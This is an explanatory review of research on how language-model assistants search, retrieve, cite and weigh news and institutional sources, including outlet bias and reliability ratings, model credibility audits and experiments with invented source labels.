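# How Language Models Decide Which Sources Count as Authoritative

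## How a source reaches an answer, and what authority means

Large language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then write their own. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on them, and all four can search the web before they answer. When they search, they have to choose which pages to read, which to rely on when pages conflict, and which to cite. These choices matter more on political questions, because people disagree about both the facts and whom to trust for them. Two voters who both want an accurate answer about crime or wages may trust different newspapers, agencies or universities to provide it.

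A *source preference* is a model's tendency to favour information from one source over equally good information from another. It can arise at several points between the question and the answer, most of which the user can't see. The easiest way to find these points is to trace one question through to its answer.

### From question to citation

Suppose a user asks whether a state's minimum wage increase reduced the number of restaurant jobs. The state labour office publishes employment counts, economists have written papers, local newspapers have interviewed owners, and a restaurant lobby and a union have each published a report.

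The assistant starts with what the model retained from training. This is a blend of the documents it learned from rather than a catalogue of them, and most claims in it are no longer linked to whoever made them. The model also retains some tendency to trust particular kinds of source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) take the position that the training text reflects human judgments of credibility and that models learn these judgments from it.

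The model then either searches or answers without searching. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models from four companies on the same 1,000 prompts. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Such differences come partly from the standing instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478. The model itself mattered more, since GPT-5.3-chat never went above 169 under any of the three sets of instructions they tried. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined logs from the spring of 2025 and found no sign of a search behind 34% of the answers from Google's Gemini models, although search was on. Those models are old now, but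 a recent source, such as last month's count from the labour office, still has no weight in an answer given without a search.

If the model does search, it writes its own queries, and their wording can favour some sources over others. A query about "minimum wage job losses" will bring up different publishers from one about "restaurant employment data". According to *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), ChatGPT splits a question into about four queries, keeps 43% of the user's words, and adds a brand the user never named to 28% of the queries. Brands hardly matter to a question about wages, but a model can add a publisher's name in the same way. *DeepStress* (2026), a test of how search agents cope with bad documents, recorded queries that named a particular outlet, restricted the search to one website, or specified "official" evidence. Such a query may help the labour office more than anything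 on its page. Some agents named a specific source more often when the documents they received were untrustworthy. Early results also affect later searches. Amani and colleagues found that models take terms for their next queries from the pages they have just received, so a lobby report returned by the first search can supply terms for the second.

*Retrieval* is the step in which a system fetches documents for the model to read. In the conversations that Amani and colleagues collected from 613 users, the search tools returned few pages per query, from five for DeepSeek to fourteen for ChatGPT. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results that ChatGPT and Grok received but were absent from Claude's. A high Google ranking does not guarantee retrieval. *What Drives AI Citations?* reports that 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 for the same queries, though about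 half came from websites that did appear there. Links from elsewhere on the web helped pages get retrieved, mostly by Gemini, but made no measurable difference to which retrieved pages ChatGPT cited.

Models often read only an extract of a source. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) built a search agent on GPT-5.4 in which each search returned five pages, with at most 10,000 characters of text from each. Under a limit like that, a result deep inside an economist's paper may never reach the model. Layout also affects how often a page is cited. When Selvam and Ghosh had a page rewritten with headings and lists instead of continuous prose, keeping the facts the same, it gained half a citation per answer on average, though its chance of being cited at all did not clearly change.

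The same experiment shows that raw citation rates can exaggerate the effect of a page's position in search results. When Selvam and Ghosh swapped the order of two matched pages and changed nothing else, position made a difference of 7.9 percentage points, and in a second set of cases it made none. The raw gap was much larger, with top-ranked pages cited 85.1% of the time and fifth-ranked pages 42.8%. Much of that gap probably reflects search engines putting better pages first. Counts of citations to left-wing and right-wing outlets have the same weakness, because they mix the model's preferences with what the search tool supplied and how good the pages were.

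Suppose the pages disagree. The labour office's count shows restaurant employment rising, and a trade blog says it is falling. A contradiction between two documents, or between a document and what the model learned in training, is called a *knowledge conflict*. The model can report both figures, choose one, or decline to answer. In earlier experiments that Schuster and colleagues review, models tended to favour passages that were more relevant or that matched their training, and claims that appeared most often. The publisher's name can also affect which claim the model favours.

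The citation comes last and is the only part most users see. In everyday use, ChatGPT cited 13.3% of the pages its searches returned, DeepSeek 34.1% and Grok 1.8%. Amani and colleagues also split answers into single claims and looked for a page that supported each one. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims rested on pages that the assistant had retrieved but not cited, so the lobby's report can shape the answer without appearing under it. They found no supporting page for at least another 15% of claims. Citations also change from one run to the next. *What Drives AI Citations?* ran the same questions twice in one day, and ChatGPT's two sets of cited pages overlapped by 15%.

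### Credibility, deference and authority

Amani and colleagues conclude that assistants prefer to cite "more authoritative" websites, but they measure authority with Tranco, a ranking of websites by popularity. By that measure, YouTube is more authoritative than any labour office, even on restaurant employment. Popularity is worth measuring, but it isn't what the user with the wage question wants.

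*Source credibility* is how far a source's identity, apart from what it says, makes its claims believable. Schuster and colleagues adopt two forms of it from earlier research on how people judge computers. *Presumed credibility* comes from general assumptions about a kind of source, such as that government statisticians count carefully or that anonymous accounts are careless. *Reputed credibility* comes from third parties' judgments of a source, such as a prize, a recommendation or a ratings company's score. A new statistical agency has presumed credibility from its first day but no reputed credibility until third parties endorse it. Both forms reach a model through the *source label*, meaning the outlet, author, institution or web address shown with a text.

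*Deference* is accepting a claim because of who makes it, without assessing the reasons for it. This can be reasonable, since people with a question about restaurant jobs can't be expected to repeat the payroll survey. An *epistemic authority* is a source whose word is treated as a sufficient reason to believe something in its field, and its authority is limited to that field. The labour office is an authority on how many people restaurants employ. It is a weaker authority on whether the wage law caused the change, because that requires a comparison with places that left their wages alone, and economists disagree about how to make it. On whether the law was worth having, its staff have the same standing as anyone else. An assistant that doesn't distinguish these questions will defer on a question of values because it was right to defer on a count.

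A source's credibility also depends on the field, which a simple ranking of source types misses. Schuster and colleagues recall a 1951 experiment in which American participants found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper. A rule that ranks newspapers above individuals gets that case wrong. They hold that trust in institutions is generally good, but that no ranking of sources is right in every context, since lobbies can capture an institution and people with little power can know things that official accounts leave out. If the head of the labour office owes the job to the governor who championed the wage rise, that affects how to read the office's press releases, and perhaps less how to read its raw counts.

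Relying on a source is justified to the extent that the weight it gets matches its record on similar questions, and would fall if that record got worse. It is bias when the weight exceeds what the record supports or comes from something else, such as fame or congenial politics. The two can look identical from outside. The standard test for the influence of a name is a *label swap*, an experiment that changes a text's source label and keeps the text fixed. If a model accepts a figure attributed to the labour office but rejects the same figure attributed to a blog, the label changed its answer. Some difference may still be justified, because a reader who knows nothing else about the figure has good reason to trust the office more. Calling the difference bias therefore also requires knowing how large it should have been.

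### Weighing sources that disagree

In simple cases, probability theory tells us how much influence each source should have. Suppose the question is whether restaurant employment rose or fell in the year after the law, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. The labour office, which is right 90% of the time on such questions, reports a rise. The blog, which is right 60% of the time, reports a fall. Suppose too that their mistakes are unrelated.

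If employment rose, the office is right and the blog is wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If it fell, the office is wrong and the blog is right, which has probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The chance that the office is right is therefore 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06), or about 0.86. Without the blog, it would be 0.90. A model that ignored the blog would be slightly overconfident, but treating the two sources as equally reliable would be a much larger error.

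Suppose a second blog, equally reliable and working independently, also reports a fall. The two products become 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036, and the chance that the office is right drops to 0.80. Enough weak sources can together outweigh a stronger one, but here it takes six such blogs to bring that chance below one half, to 0.44.

All of this depends on the blogs being independent. If the second merely copied the first, it would agree whether the first was right or wrong, so its agreement adds no evidence and the answer should stay at 0.86. Likewise, a post copied to five other sites still counts as one source. This matters in practice because of the *repetition effect*, the tendency of language models to favour a claim that appears more than once, even from the same source. Most real cases fall between copying and full independence. If two bloggers read the same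 lobby survey and each added some reporting of their own, they should count as more than one source but less than two.

The 90% accuracy rate also has to apply to the kind of claim in dispute. An office may be that accurate across everything it publishes but much less accurate on the few figures that could embarrass its minister. If it is right only 60% of the time on those figures, it is no more reliable on them than the first blog, and its official status should not settle the dispute.

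The calculation so far is pure deference, because it uses only track records. Suppose the first blogger publishes a document suggesting that the office left out a whole county, and that such a document is ten times more likely to turn up if employment fell than if it rose. The odds in favour of the office drop from 6:1 to 6:10, and its chance of being right falls from 0.86 to about 0.38. A system that uses only the sources' names cannot make that correction. Even without the document, the office is wrong about one time in seven, so an answer that gives its figure and mentions the dispute is more accurate than one that gives the figure alone.

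### How outlets get leaning scores

Nobody gives a model the numbers 90% and 60%. Researchers who study source preferences don't have them either, so they use published scores for whole outlets instead. A *leaning score* places an outlet on the left-right scale, based on either its audience or human ratings.

Yang, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *DomainDemo*, scored over 129,000 websites by the political party of the people who shared them, rather than by their content. They matched more than 1.5 million Twitter accounts to American voter records and counted the accounts that shared links to each site between May 2011 and April 2022. If *r* is the fraction of the panel's Republicans who shared a site at least once, and *d* is the fraction of its Democrats who did, the site's score is (*r* − *d*) / (*r* + *d*). Scores run from −1, for a site that only Democrats shared, to +1, for one that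 only Republicans shared. The score of cnn.com is −0.132, which means a Republican was about 77% as likely as a Democrat to have shared it. A data company inferred each person's party because its files lacked party registration for 20 states. Where registration existed, the inferred party matched it 94% of the time.

This score measures a site's audience, and someone who shares an article to mock it counts as much as someone who admires it. News9.com, a local station in Oklahoma City, scores +0.297, which may reflect who lives in Oklahoma more than the station itself. Zero is also a less natural midpoint than it looks, because Democrats in the panel shared 74.9 different sites each on average and Republicans 54.5, a difference that Yang and colleagues acknowledge the formula ignores. A site that both parties shared in exact proportion to those averages would score about −0.16, which puts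 cnn.com slightly to the right of the typical site.

Researchers then divide the scale into groups. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, classifies a site as right-leaning above +0.33 and left-leaning below −0.33. At either cutoff, members of one party were about twice as likely to share the site as members of the other. Both cnn.com and the Oklahoma station are in the centre group. A claim that an assistant "cites left-leaning sources" depends a good deal on the cutoffs used.

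Human raters look at the content instead. AllSides (2026), an American company that publishes bias ratings, describes a survey in which six reviewers, two each from the left, centre and right, judge 15 headlines and 7 articles drawn at random from an outlet's homepage over several days. The company averages their scores on a scale from −6 to +6, giving more weight to the articles. The first outlet reviewed this way was *The Bulwark*, a site founded by conservative critics of Donald Trump. Its rating moved from Lean Right to Left, at −3.57. The articles that reviewers identified as left-wing were all attacks on Trump or his policies. Adding reviewers would not settle whether a conservative who attacks a Republican president has moved left, because that depends on what "left" means.

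For other ratings, AllSides removes all branding and asks ordinary readers to rate the articles' bias. In one round in December 2024, 761 people rated work from five outlets, including the Associated Press and Breitbart. Hiding the name keeps an outlet's reputation out of its score, but the score still isn't objective. AllSides tells its readers that no strictly accurate measurement of bias exists.

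Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology* gives a third definition of leaning, based on the positions an outlet promotes. The outlet's economic views make up 35% of the score and its social views another 35%, while balance in news reporting and editorial bias count for 15% each. A newspaper with balanced news reporting can therefore still score far to the left or right. None of these methods identifies a *partisan site*, one run to advance a party or candidate, openly or not, because doing so requires finding out who owns the site.

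### How outlets get reliability ratings

An expert whom Poynter (2021) interviewed about media bias charts stressed that an outlet's leaning is different from its accuracy, and that readers should also look at the quality of its reporting and editing. A *reliability rating* scores an outlet's factual accuracy and editorial practice.

NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* sets out nine pass-or-fail tests worth a total of 100 points. A site earns 22 points for not publishing false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level, and 18 for gathering information responsibly. It earns 12.5 points each for correcting errors and for separating news from opinion, and 10 for honest headlines. The remaining 25 points are for transparency about owners, advertising, editors and authors. A site that failed the two heaviest tests and passed the other seven would score 60, which NewsGuard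 labels "Credible with Exceptions". A site that never printed an error and failed only the transparency tests would score 75, one label higher. So a score of 90 does not mean that an outlet is right 90% of the time, and it cannot be used that way in the calculation about the labour office.

The credibility score at Media Bias/Fact Check combines even more factors. An outlet can earn up to four points for factual reporting, three for lack of bias, two for high traffic, and one for having existed ten years. It needs six points for a "High Credibility" rating. A new, little-read site with a strong slant and a perfect factual record gets five, and rates as medium. The number of failed fact checks over five years determines 40% of the factual reporting score. That number isn't adjusted for how much an outlet publishes or how often fact-checkers look at it, even though a large outlet has more chances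 to fail.

To reduce the effect of such quirks, researchers combine lists. Yang uses a list that merges NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check and several others into a single score from 0 to 1 for 11,520 websites, using a statistical method that extracts what the lists have in common. It covered 71.5% of the news sites that AI search systems cited in Yang's data. Combining lists helps if the raters err independently, as with the blogs. But the raters are not entirely separate. NewsGuard gives Media Bias/Fact Check 100 out of 100, and UNC's *Methods and Data* cites that score as evidence that Media Bias/Fact Check is reliable.

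Raters acknowledge that their ratings involve judgment. NewsGuard uses the phrase "in NewsGuard's judgment" throughout its criteria, and Media Bias/Fact Check says there is no universally accepted scientific formula for political bias. Ad Fontes Media's *Content Analysis Methodology Paper 1* (2024) reports a complaint that charts like the company's suggest a balance that doesn't exist by placing outlets on both the left and the right.

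Conservatives complain that NewsGuard's scores punish their side. The US Federal Trade Commission investigated the company and, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, accused it of trying to suppress conservative speech. NewsGuard sued in February 2026, calling the investigation retaliation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NewsGuard Sues FTC Over Probe Into Alleged Advertising Boycotts* (2026). In April the commission dropped the investigation after three large advertising agencies agreed not to collude in using such ratings to steer their spending, The Washington Times (2026) reported. That resolved a question about advertising but not whether the scores were fair. The scores also matter for assistants because NewsGuard licenses its data to AI companies. Sibarium (2026) attacks this arrangement in *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*.

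*NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets* (Vazquez, 2023), published by the conservative Media Research Center, reports the best-known number in the dispute, that liberal outlets scored 25 points higher on average than right-leaning ones. Biased raters would produce such a gap, but so would fair raters if the right-leaning outlets in the comparison published more falsehoods or corrected fewer of them. The average alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Fact-checkers would have to assess individual claims from both groups without knowing which outlet each came from, and the two camps would have to agree beforehand on which outlets to compare.

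## Asking models to rate sources

The simplest way to study how a model judges sources is to ask it. Researchers give it an outlet's name or web address, request a credibility score, and compare the answer with expert ratings. A model's stated rating doesn't always predict which source it will follow when documents conflict, but the method is easy to apply to thousands of outlets. The comparison is difficult because people dispute the expert ratings, and those ratings may have been in the models' training data.

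### Rating a website from its address

Yang and Menczer (2023) applied the method to 7,523 news sites in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*. The final version, published in 2025, covers nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5. These 2024 models are several generations old, and current ones may behave differently.

The prompt gave the model one web address, such as reuters.com, with instructions to rate the site's credibility from 0 (very low) to 1 (very high) and explain the rating briefly. If the model had no information about the site, it was to return −1. The prompt included no headlines or articles, so the model could rely only on its training. GPT-4o rated Reuters 1.0 and described it as a well-established organisation known for accurate reporting. The other eight models all rated it above 0.9.

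Yang and Menczer took their expert ratings from the merged list that Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) built in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*. Yang later used the same list to study AI search. It rates Reuters at 1.00, the *New York Times* at 0.86, Fox News at 0.53, Breitbart at 0.30 and Infowars at 0.05.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two such lists agree on the order of the outlets. With *n* outlets and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between an outlet's positions in the two lists. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. If a model ranks those five outlets as the experts do, except that it puts Breitbart above Fox News, two outlets have each moved one place, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The correlation depends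 only on the order of the outlets, not on their scores. A model that rated all five between 0.95 and 0.99, in the experts' order, would get a perfect 1 even though it rated Infowars as highly credible.

On average, the nine models' ratings correlated at 0.79 with one another but only 0.50 with the experts' ratings. If each model's ratings were the experts' ratings plus independent errors, two models would correlate at only about 0.25 (0.50 × 0.50). The models' ratings must therefore share something that the experts' ratings lack. Yang and Menczer suspect that models summarise descriptions of outlets from their training text, much of which the models have in common. If so, agreement among several models is only weak evidence that a rating is right.

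These averages cover the 3,077 sites (40.9%) that every model rated. Among models from the same company, larger ones returned −1 more often, and all models did so more often for obscure sites. Smaller models tended to rate sites they had failed to identify. Yang and Menczer checked the answers for 200 sites by hand and found that five of the nine models had mistaken aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. A model that rates every site may simply be worse at detecting when it lacks information about one.

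### Political lean and partisan identities

Yang and Menczer had audience-based political leaning scores for 2,683 of the sites. Left-leaning sites in their data had higher expert ratings, so they subtracted each site's expert rating from the model's rating. Relative to the experts, seven of the nine models rated left-leaning sites more favorably than right-leaning ones. The paper's abstract attributes this lean to all nine, but the lean was not statistically significant for GPT-4 or o1-mini.

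The size of the lean is harder to tell. For most models, Yang and Menczer published test statistics instead of a gap in points, and with so many sites even a small gap can be statistically significant. The subtraction is also valid only if models and experts use the scale in the same way. Suppose experts give a left-leaning site 0.7 and a right-leaning site 0.5, and a model that spreads its scores more widely gives them 0.8 and 0.4. The left-leaning site then looks overrated and the right-leaning site underrated, even if the model ignores politics. Comparing left-leaning and right-leaning sites that have the same expert score would avoid this problem.

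The researchers then added a sentence telling the model that it identified as a Democrat, an Independent or a Republican. All nine models favoured right-leaning sites in the Republican role, and all but o1-mini favoured left-leaning sites in the Democratic role. In the Independent role, five models showed no significant lean and four leaned liberal, though less strongly than in the Democratic role. Every model's default ratings were closest to its Independent ratings, then to its Democratic ones. The Independent ratings also matched the experts' ratings better than the default ratings did, and the average of all three roles matched them about as well.

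A single sentence could therefore reverse the lean, so the lean depends on both the model and its instructions. An assistant's standing instructions, or stored information about a user's politics, might also change its ratings. Yang and Menczer warn that models tailored to users' views could worsen echo chambers.

### Comparing models with the public

In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) asked whose opinions the models' ratings resemble. They tested Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-OSS 120B on 27 American and 20 German outlets, and used Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings as the expert opinion. For American public opinion, they used YouGov polls on trust in each outlet and AllSides surveys on its political leaning, both broken down by party. For German opinion, they used the Medienkompass survey, which separates seven groups, four defined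 by ideology and three by attitude to the mainstream media.

Americans and models largely agreed on where outlets stand politically. The models' placements correlated at 0.67 to 0.76 with those of Democrats, Independents and Republicans. Credibility divided them much more:

| US credibility ratings | Correlation with the three models | Correlation with Media Bias/Fact Check |
|---|---|---|
| Media Bias/Fact Check | 0.80 to 0.84 | – |
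| Democrats | 0.36 to 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Independents | −0.05 to 0.14 | 0.77 |
| Republicans | −0.24 to −0.01 | −0.47 |

Among the public, the models' ratings came closest to those of Democrats, which Wenzel Neves and colleagues describe as alignment with the centre-left. But the match is weak. With 27 outlets, a correlation has to reach about 0.38 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only two of the models' correlations with any party do, although the paper marks some smaller ones as significant. Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that the models may appear to lean left because their ratings are close to those of experts, which also resemble the left's more than the right's.

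The figures for Independents suggest that a model's credibility ratings depend on which aspect of credibility it is asked about. The experts and Independents agreed at 0.77, so if both columns used the same model ratings, models that agreed with the experts at 0.80 would have to agree with Independents at more than 0.2. Their actual agreement with Independents was lower. This is probably because the researchers matched each prompt to the survey being compared, so the models rated "factual reporting" for one comparison and "trustworthiness" for the other. The models seem to have ranked the outlets quite differently on the two.

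The German results were more mixed. The models' ratings again agreed closely with the expert ratings (0.86 to 0.93), but the closest public camp depended on the model. Mixtral's and Llama's ratings were closest to those of people critical of the mainstream media, and GPT-OSS's to those of the conservative left. Llama's ratings agreed more with the liberal right (0.57) than with the liberal left (0.45), while the other two models' ratings were generally closer to those of the left-wing camps. With only 20 outlets, a few different ratings could change that order.

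The models received each question in both English and German, and the language made little difference. GPT-OSS was slightly more accurate on factual reporting in English. It also gave a usable answer to 93.6% of English prompts and 89.0% of German ones, refusing the rest.

### Memory or assessment

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between recalling an outlet's rating and reasoning to a new one. High agreement with Media Bias/Fact Check is weaker evidence that a model can judge outlets itself if it has memorised the site's ratings. Wenzel Neves and colleagues searched the models' explanations for the names of their rating sources and found at least one in 1.8% of GPT-OSS's explanations, 0.04% of Llama's and none of Mixtral's. These figures are a minimum for how often the models recalled ratings, since a model can use a remembered rating without naming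 its source.

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) had six models classify 2,286 English-language outlets as reliable or unreliable from their homepage text, then compared the answers with NewsGuard's. They scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 with the homepage text and 0.77 with only the web address, so the text added almost nothing. The model may not have used the text, or the text may have confirmed what it already associated with the outlet's name. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell further without the text, from 0.86 to 0.78.

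In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed a model images of the same six non-political articles under the names of eight outlets, changing only the name, and asked whether the source was credible. The model ranked the outlets in nearly the same order as Media Bias/Fact Check's factual ratings, with a correlation of 0.88. But it placed the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*, the reverse of Media Bias/Fact Check's order. This suggests that the model drew on the outlets' general reputations rather than copying one list.

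Loru and colleagues also asked the models to justify their ratings with keywords. For reliable outlets, the models gave terms about neutrality, transparency and factual reporting. For unreliable ones, they gave "misinformation", "conspiracy" and "bias". When asked which words on the page had determined the rating, they often listed "trump", "biden" and "deep state" for unreliable outlets. These lists are weak evidence of how a model reached its rating. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, includes the prompt, which puts the rating before the keywords in the requested output. Models generate text in sequence, so a model that followed this format produced its rating before any justification.

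In a smaller test, 50 people in Rome and a Gemini agent rated Italian outlets following the same steps. Each chose and ranked five of six criteria, then read the homepage and up to two articles. Both ranked factual accuracy first. Gemini consistently placed transparency about ownership in its top three, while people often put it last and cared more about tone and writing. On the 27 outlets that both rated, the people's verdicts had no clear relation to NewsGuard's, and Gemini rejected 77% of the outlets the people considered reliable. Gemini ranked the criteria more like professional raters do, but it also rejected many outlets that NewsGuard accepts.

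Models have less information to draw on when they rate outlets that appear rarely in their training text. Prama and Islam (2025), in *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, gave nine models nearly the same prompt that Yang and Menczer used, this time for Bangladesh's 20 most popular outlets. The models' ratings correlated at 0.72 with one another and 0.45 with human ratings, only slightly below the figures for the mostly better-known sites. The human benchmark was limited, however, because it came from 32 people in journalism and media studies, most of them young. Two outlets received a perfect average of 1.0 after the researchers dropped answers from respondents who didn't know them.

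Prama and Islam conclude that six of the models favoured the Awami League, one of the two main parties, and that its outlets scored about 1.5 times as high as those of its rival, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party. But their respondents labelled only one of the 20 outlets as partisan, so the comparison depends on the models' own party labels. These differed from the respondents' labels for 10% to 80% of outlets, depending on the model. A model that wrongly assigns a respected newspaper to the Awami League will appear to favour the party. The audit is better evidence that models mislabel unfamiliar outlets than that they favour a Bangladeshi party.

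### Separating bias from differences in accuracy

There is more evidence for the American lean. Among outlets that NewsGuard considers reliable, Loru and colleagues found that all six models wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. They attribute this to training text in which extremist rhetoric and misinformation often appear together, which leads models to penalise legitimate conservative journalism for sharing vocabulary with conspiracy sites. If they are right, this is still bias in the sense used earlier. But NewsGuard's pass mark is 60 out of 100, and if right-leaning outlets that pass tend to score closer to 60 than to 100, even a fair model would reject more of them.

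Both audits treat the experts as correct, an assumption conservative critics reject. Lin and colleagues found broad agreement among six sets of expert ratings but acknowledge that merging the sets cannot remove a bias common to all six. A better test needs a benchmark that fact-checkers didn't create.

Politically balanced crowds are one candidate. *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter* collected ratings from 970 Americans, averaged them separately for people who preferred each party, and then averaged the two results. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* reports that ratings from such crowds correlate extremely highly with those of fact-checkers and NewsGuard, and infers that ideological bias among fact-checkers is unlikely to explain the lower ratings of right-leaning outlets.

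That is real evidence, but giving each party equal weight doesn't guarantee equal influence on the ranking. Suppose Democrats rate one outlet 0.9 and another 0.1, while Republicans rate them 0.4 and 0.6. The averages are 0.65 and 0.35, so the crowd's ranking matches the Democrats' because their ratings are further apart. A similar effect could explain why, in Wenzel Neves and colleagues' data, Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings correlate at 0.70 with those of the American public as a whole but at −0.47 with those of Republicans.

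Community Notes, which lets users of X add corrections to posts, offers a benchmark based on agreement across a diverse group of users. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found that it flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, although Republicans were not meaningfully overrepresented on the platform. The study covers what individuals post, not what outlets publish, and its results depend on which posts users choose to annotate. Still, these results and the crowd ratings together make it likely that part of the gap in expert scores reflects a real difference in accuracy.

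To explain why Yang and Menczer's models were harder on right-leaning sites than the experts were, researchers would need the blind check of individual claims that would also help settle the dispute over NewsGuard. The claims would have to be similarly difficult across outlets, since a football score is easier to get right than a crime trend. Researchers could then compare the model's ratings of left-leaning and right-leaning outlets that have the same accuracy rate. Suppose that, among outlets that are right 90% of the time, the model's ratings average 0.80 for those that lean left and 0.65 for those that lean right. Measured accuracy cannot account for that 0.15 gap. If the gap disappeared among matched outlets but remained across the full list, differences in accuracy would explain it. If it only shrank among matched outlets, accuracy would explain only part of it. The check would be a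 lot of work, because distinguishing an outlet that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 85% of the time takes roughly 700 claims from each.

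## Experiments with contradictory facts from invented sources

Researchers give a model documents that contradict each other and record which document's answer it adopts. This tests which source the model follows, rather than which it rates highly.

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, an early experiment of this kind, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected web pages that gave opposite answers to contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, one extract for "yes" and one for "no", and measured how often the models' answers matched each extract. Adding scientific references to an extract, or rewriting it in a more objective tone, generally made no difference or made it less convincing. Adding an opening line that gave the user's question as the topic made it more convincing. Wan and colleagues concluded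 that models relied on relevance and largely ignored the signs of credibility that people look for. But they left out each page's web address, date and headings, so they tested the effect of a text's style without testing the effect of its publisher's reputation.

On style, *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that the internal activations of two later models, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think, distinguished legitimate research methods from specious ones, but not possible statistics from impossible ones. Even when the models detected a flaw, this did not lead them to discount the source. Schuster and colleagues tested the effect of names by swapping the source labels.

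### How the experiment measured a preference

The 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model read two tables about the same fictional person, building, event or other entity. The tables differed in only one attribute. In one pair, the tables gave a small business owner named Sarah Kim different birth dates, 15 October 1986 and 14 August 1987. The model had to answer A or B.

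Schuster and colleagues made 7,440 such pairs from 373 fictional entities, so no model could have learned the right answer in training. Without source labels, the models chose the altered value between 49% and 54% of the time, which suggests the two versions were about equally plausible. The invented sources included agencies such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, newspapers with typical American titles and fictional towns, people with common names, and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505.

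The measure of source preference, SP, is a subtraction:

SP = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

P(A) is the probability that the model answers A rather than B. The researchers read this probability directly from the model instead of from its written answers. A positive SP means that A's source label helped A more than B's label helped B. Averaging SP over all the pairs gives a model's preference for one type of source over another.

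The researchers ran every pair in both orders because many models favour a table because of its position. Suppose the registry's table comes first and a social media user's comes second. Without labels, a model that strongly favours the first table gives the registry's date a probability of 0.95. With labels, it gives 0.97, so SP is 0.02. In the reverse order, adding labels raises the probability of the registry's date from 0.05 to 0.25, so SP is 0.20. The average SP across both orders is 0.11. Testing only the first order would have made the registry's name look almost irrelevant, because the probability was already so high that it had little room to rise.

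In the same example, the model still gives the social media user's date a probability of 0.75 when the order is reversed. SP measures how far a label moves the probabilities, and a label can move them a lot without changing the answer. Among the 13 models, those with a stronger position bias tended to show weaker source preferences (correlation of −0.4), so Schuster and colleagues consider their estimates conservative.

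### Governments first, individuals last

All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, 11 models favoured both kinds of institution (governments and newspapers) over both kinds of individual (people and social media users). The combined ranking put governments first and newspapers second. That ranking stayed the same when the researchers changed the answer letters to numbers, reworded the instructions, or stopped drawing attention to the sources. Individual models' rankings were less stable, and only nine models put both kinds of institution on top when the instructions were reworded.

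Some of this preference is reasonable, since a civil registry is a good source for a date of birth. The researchers matched their agencies to the type of entity, so the result reflects both trust in government and trust in the relevant agency.

All the models also tended to favour more popular sources, preferring newspapers with a circulation of 25,000 to 600,000 over those with 100 to 5,000, and social media users with at least 1,000 followers over those with fewer than 100. To check whether any large number would have the same effect, the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an "Article ID", and the preference disappeared. The models were therefore responding to audience size, which is weak evidence that a source has someone's date of birth right.

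Academic titles had much less effect. When a "Prof. Evan Mason" contradicted a "Mr. Jared Baker", most models only slightly favoured the professor. They also slightly favoured local newspapers, women and older people. A professor has no special knowledge of a stranger's birthday, so this result is weak evidence of how models treat experts in their own field. Other experiments have tested that.

When two equally plausible tables contradict each other and neither has a source label, the sensible response is that the question can't be answered. Schuster and colleagues offered that option in a separate run. Seven of the 13 models gave "Can't be answered" a probability below 4%, with or without sources. Some larger models gave it far more, such as Qwen2.5 32B (59% without sources and 46% with them), but OLMo 2 32B gave it only 0.2% either way. In 11 models, adding the option did not change the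 ranking of source types.

Models also leave contradictions unmentioned when the question isn't multiple choice. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) placed two conflicting statements in texts of about 1,000 words and told models to answer a question with only a name. Almost every time, the models gave one answer without mentioning the other. Without that instruction, they reported more contradictions but still missed a large majority.

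### Stated preferences and behaviour

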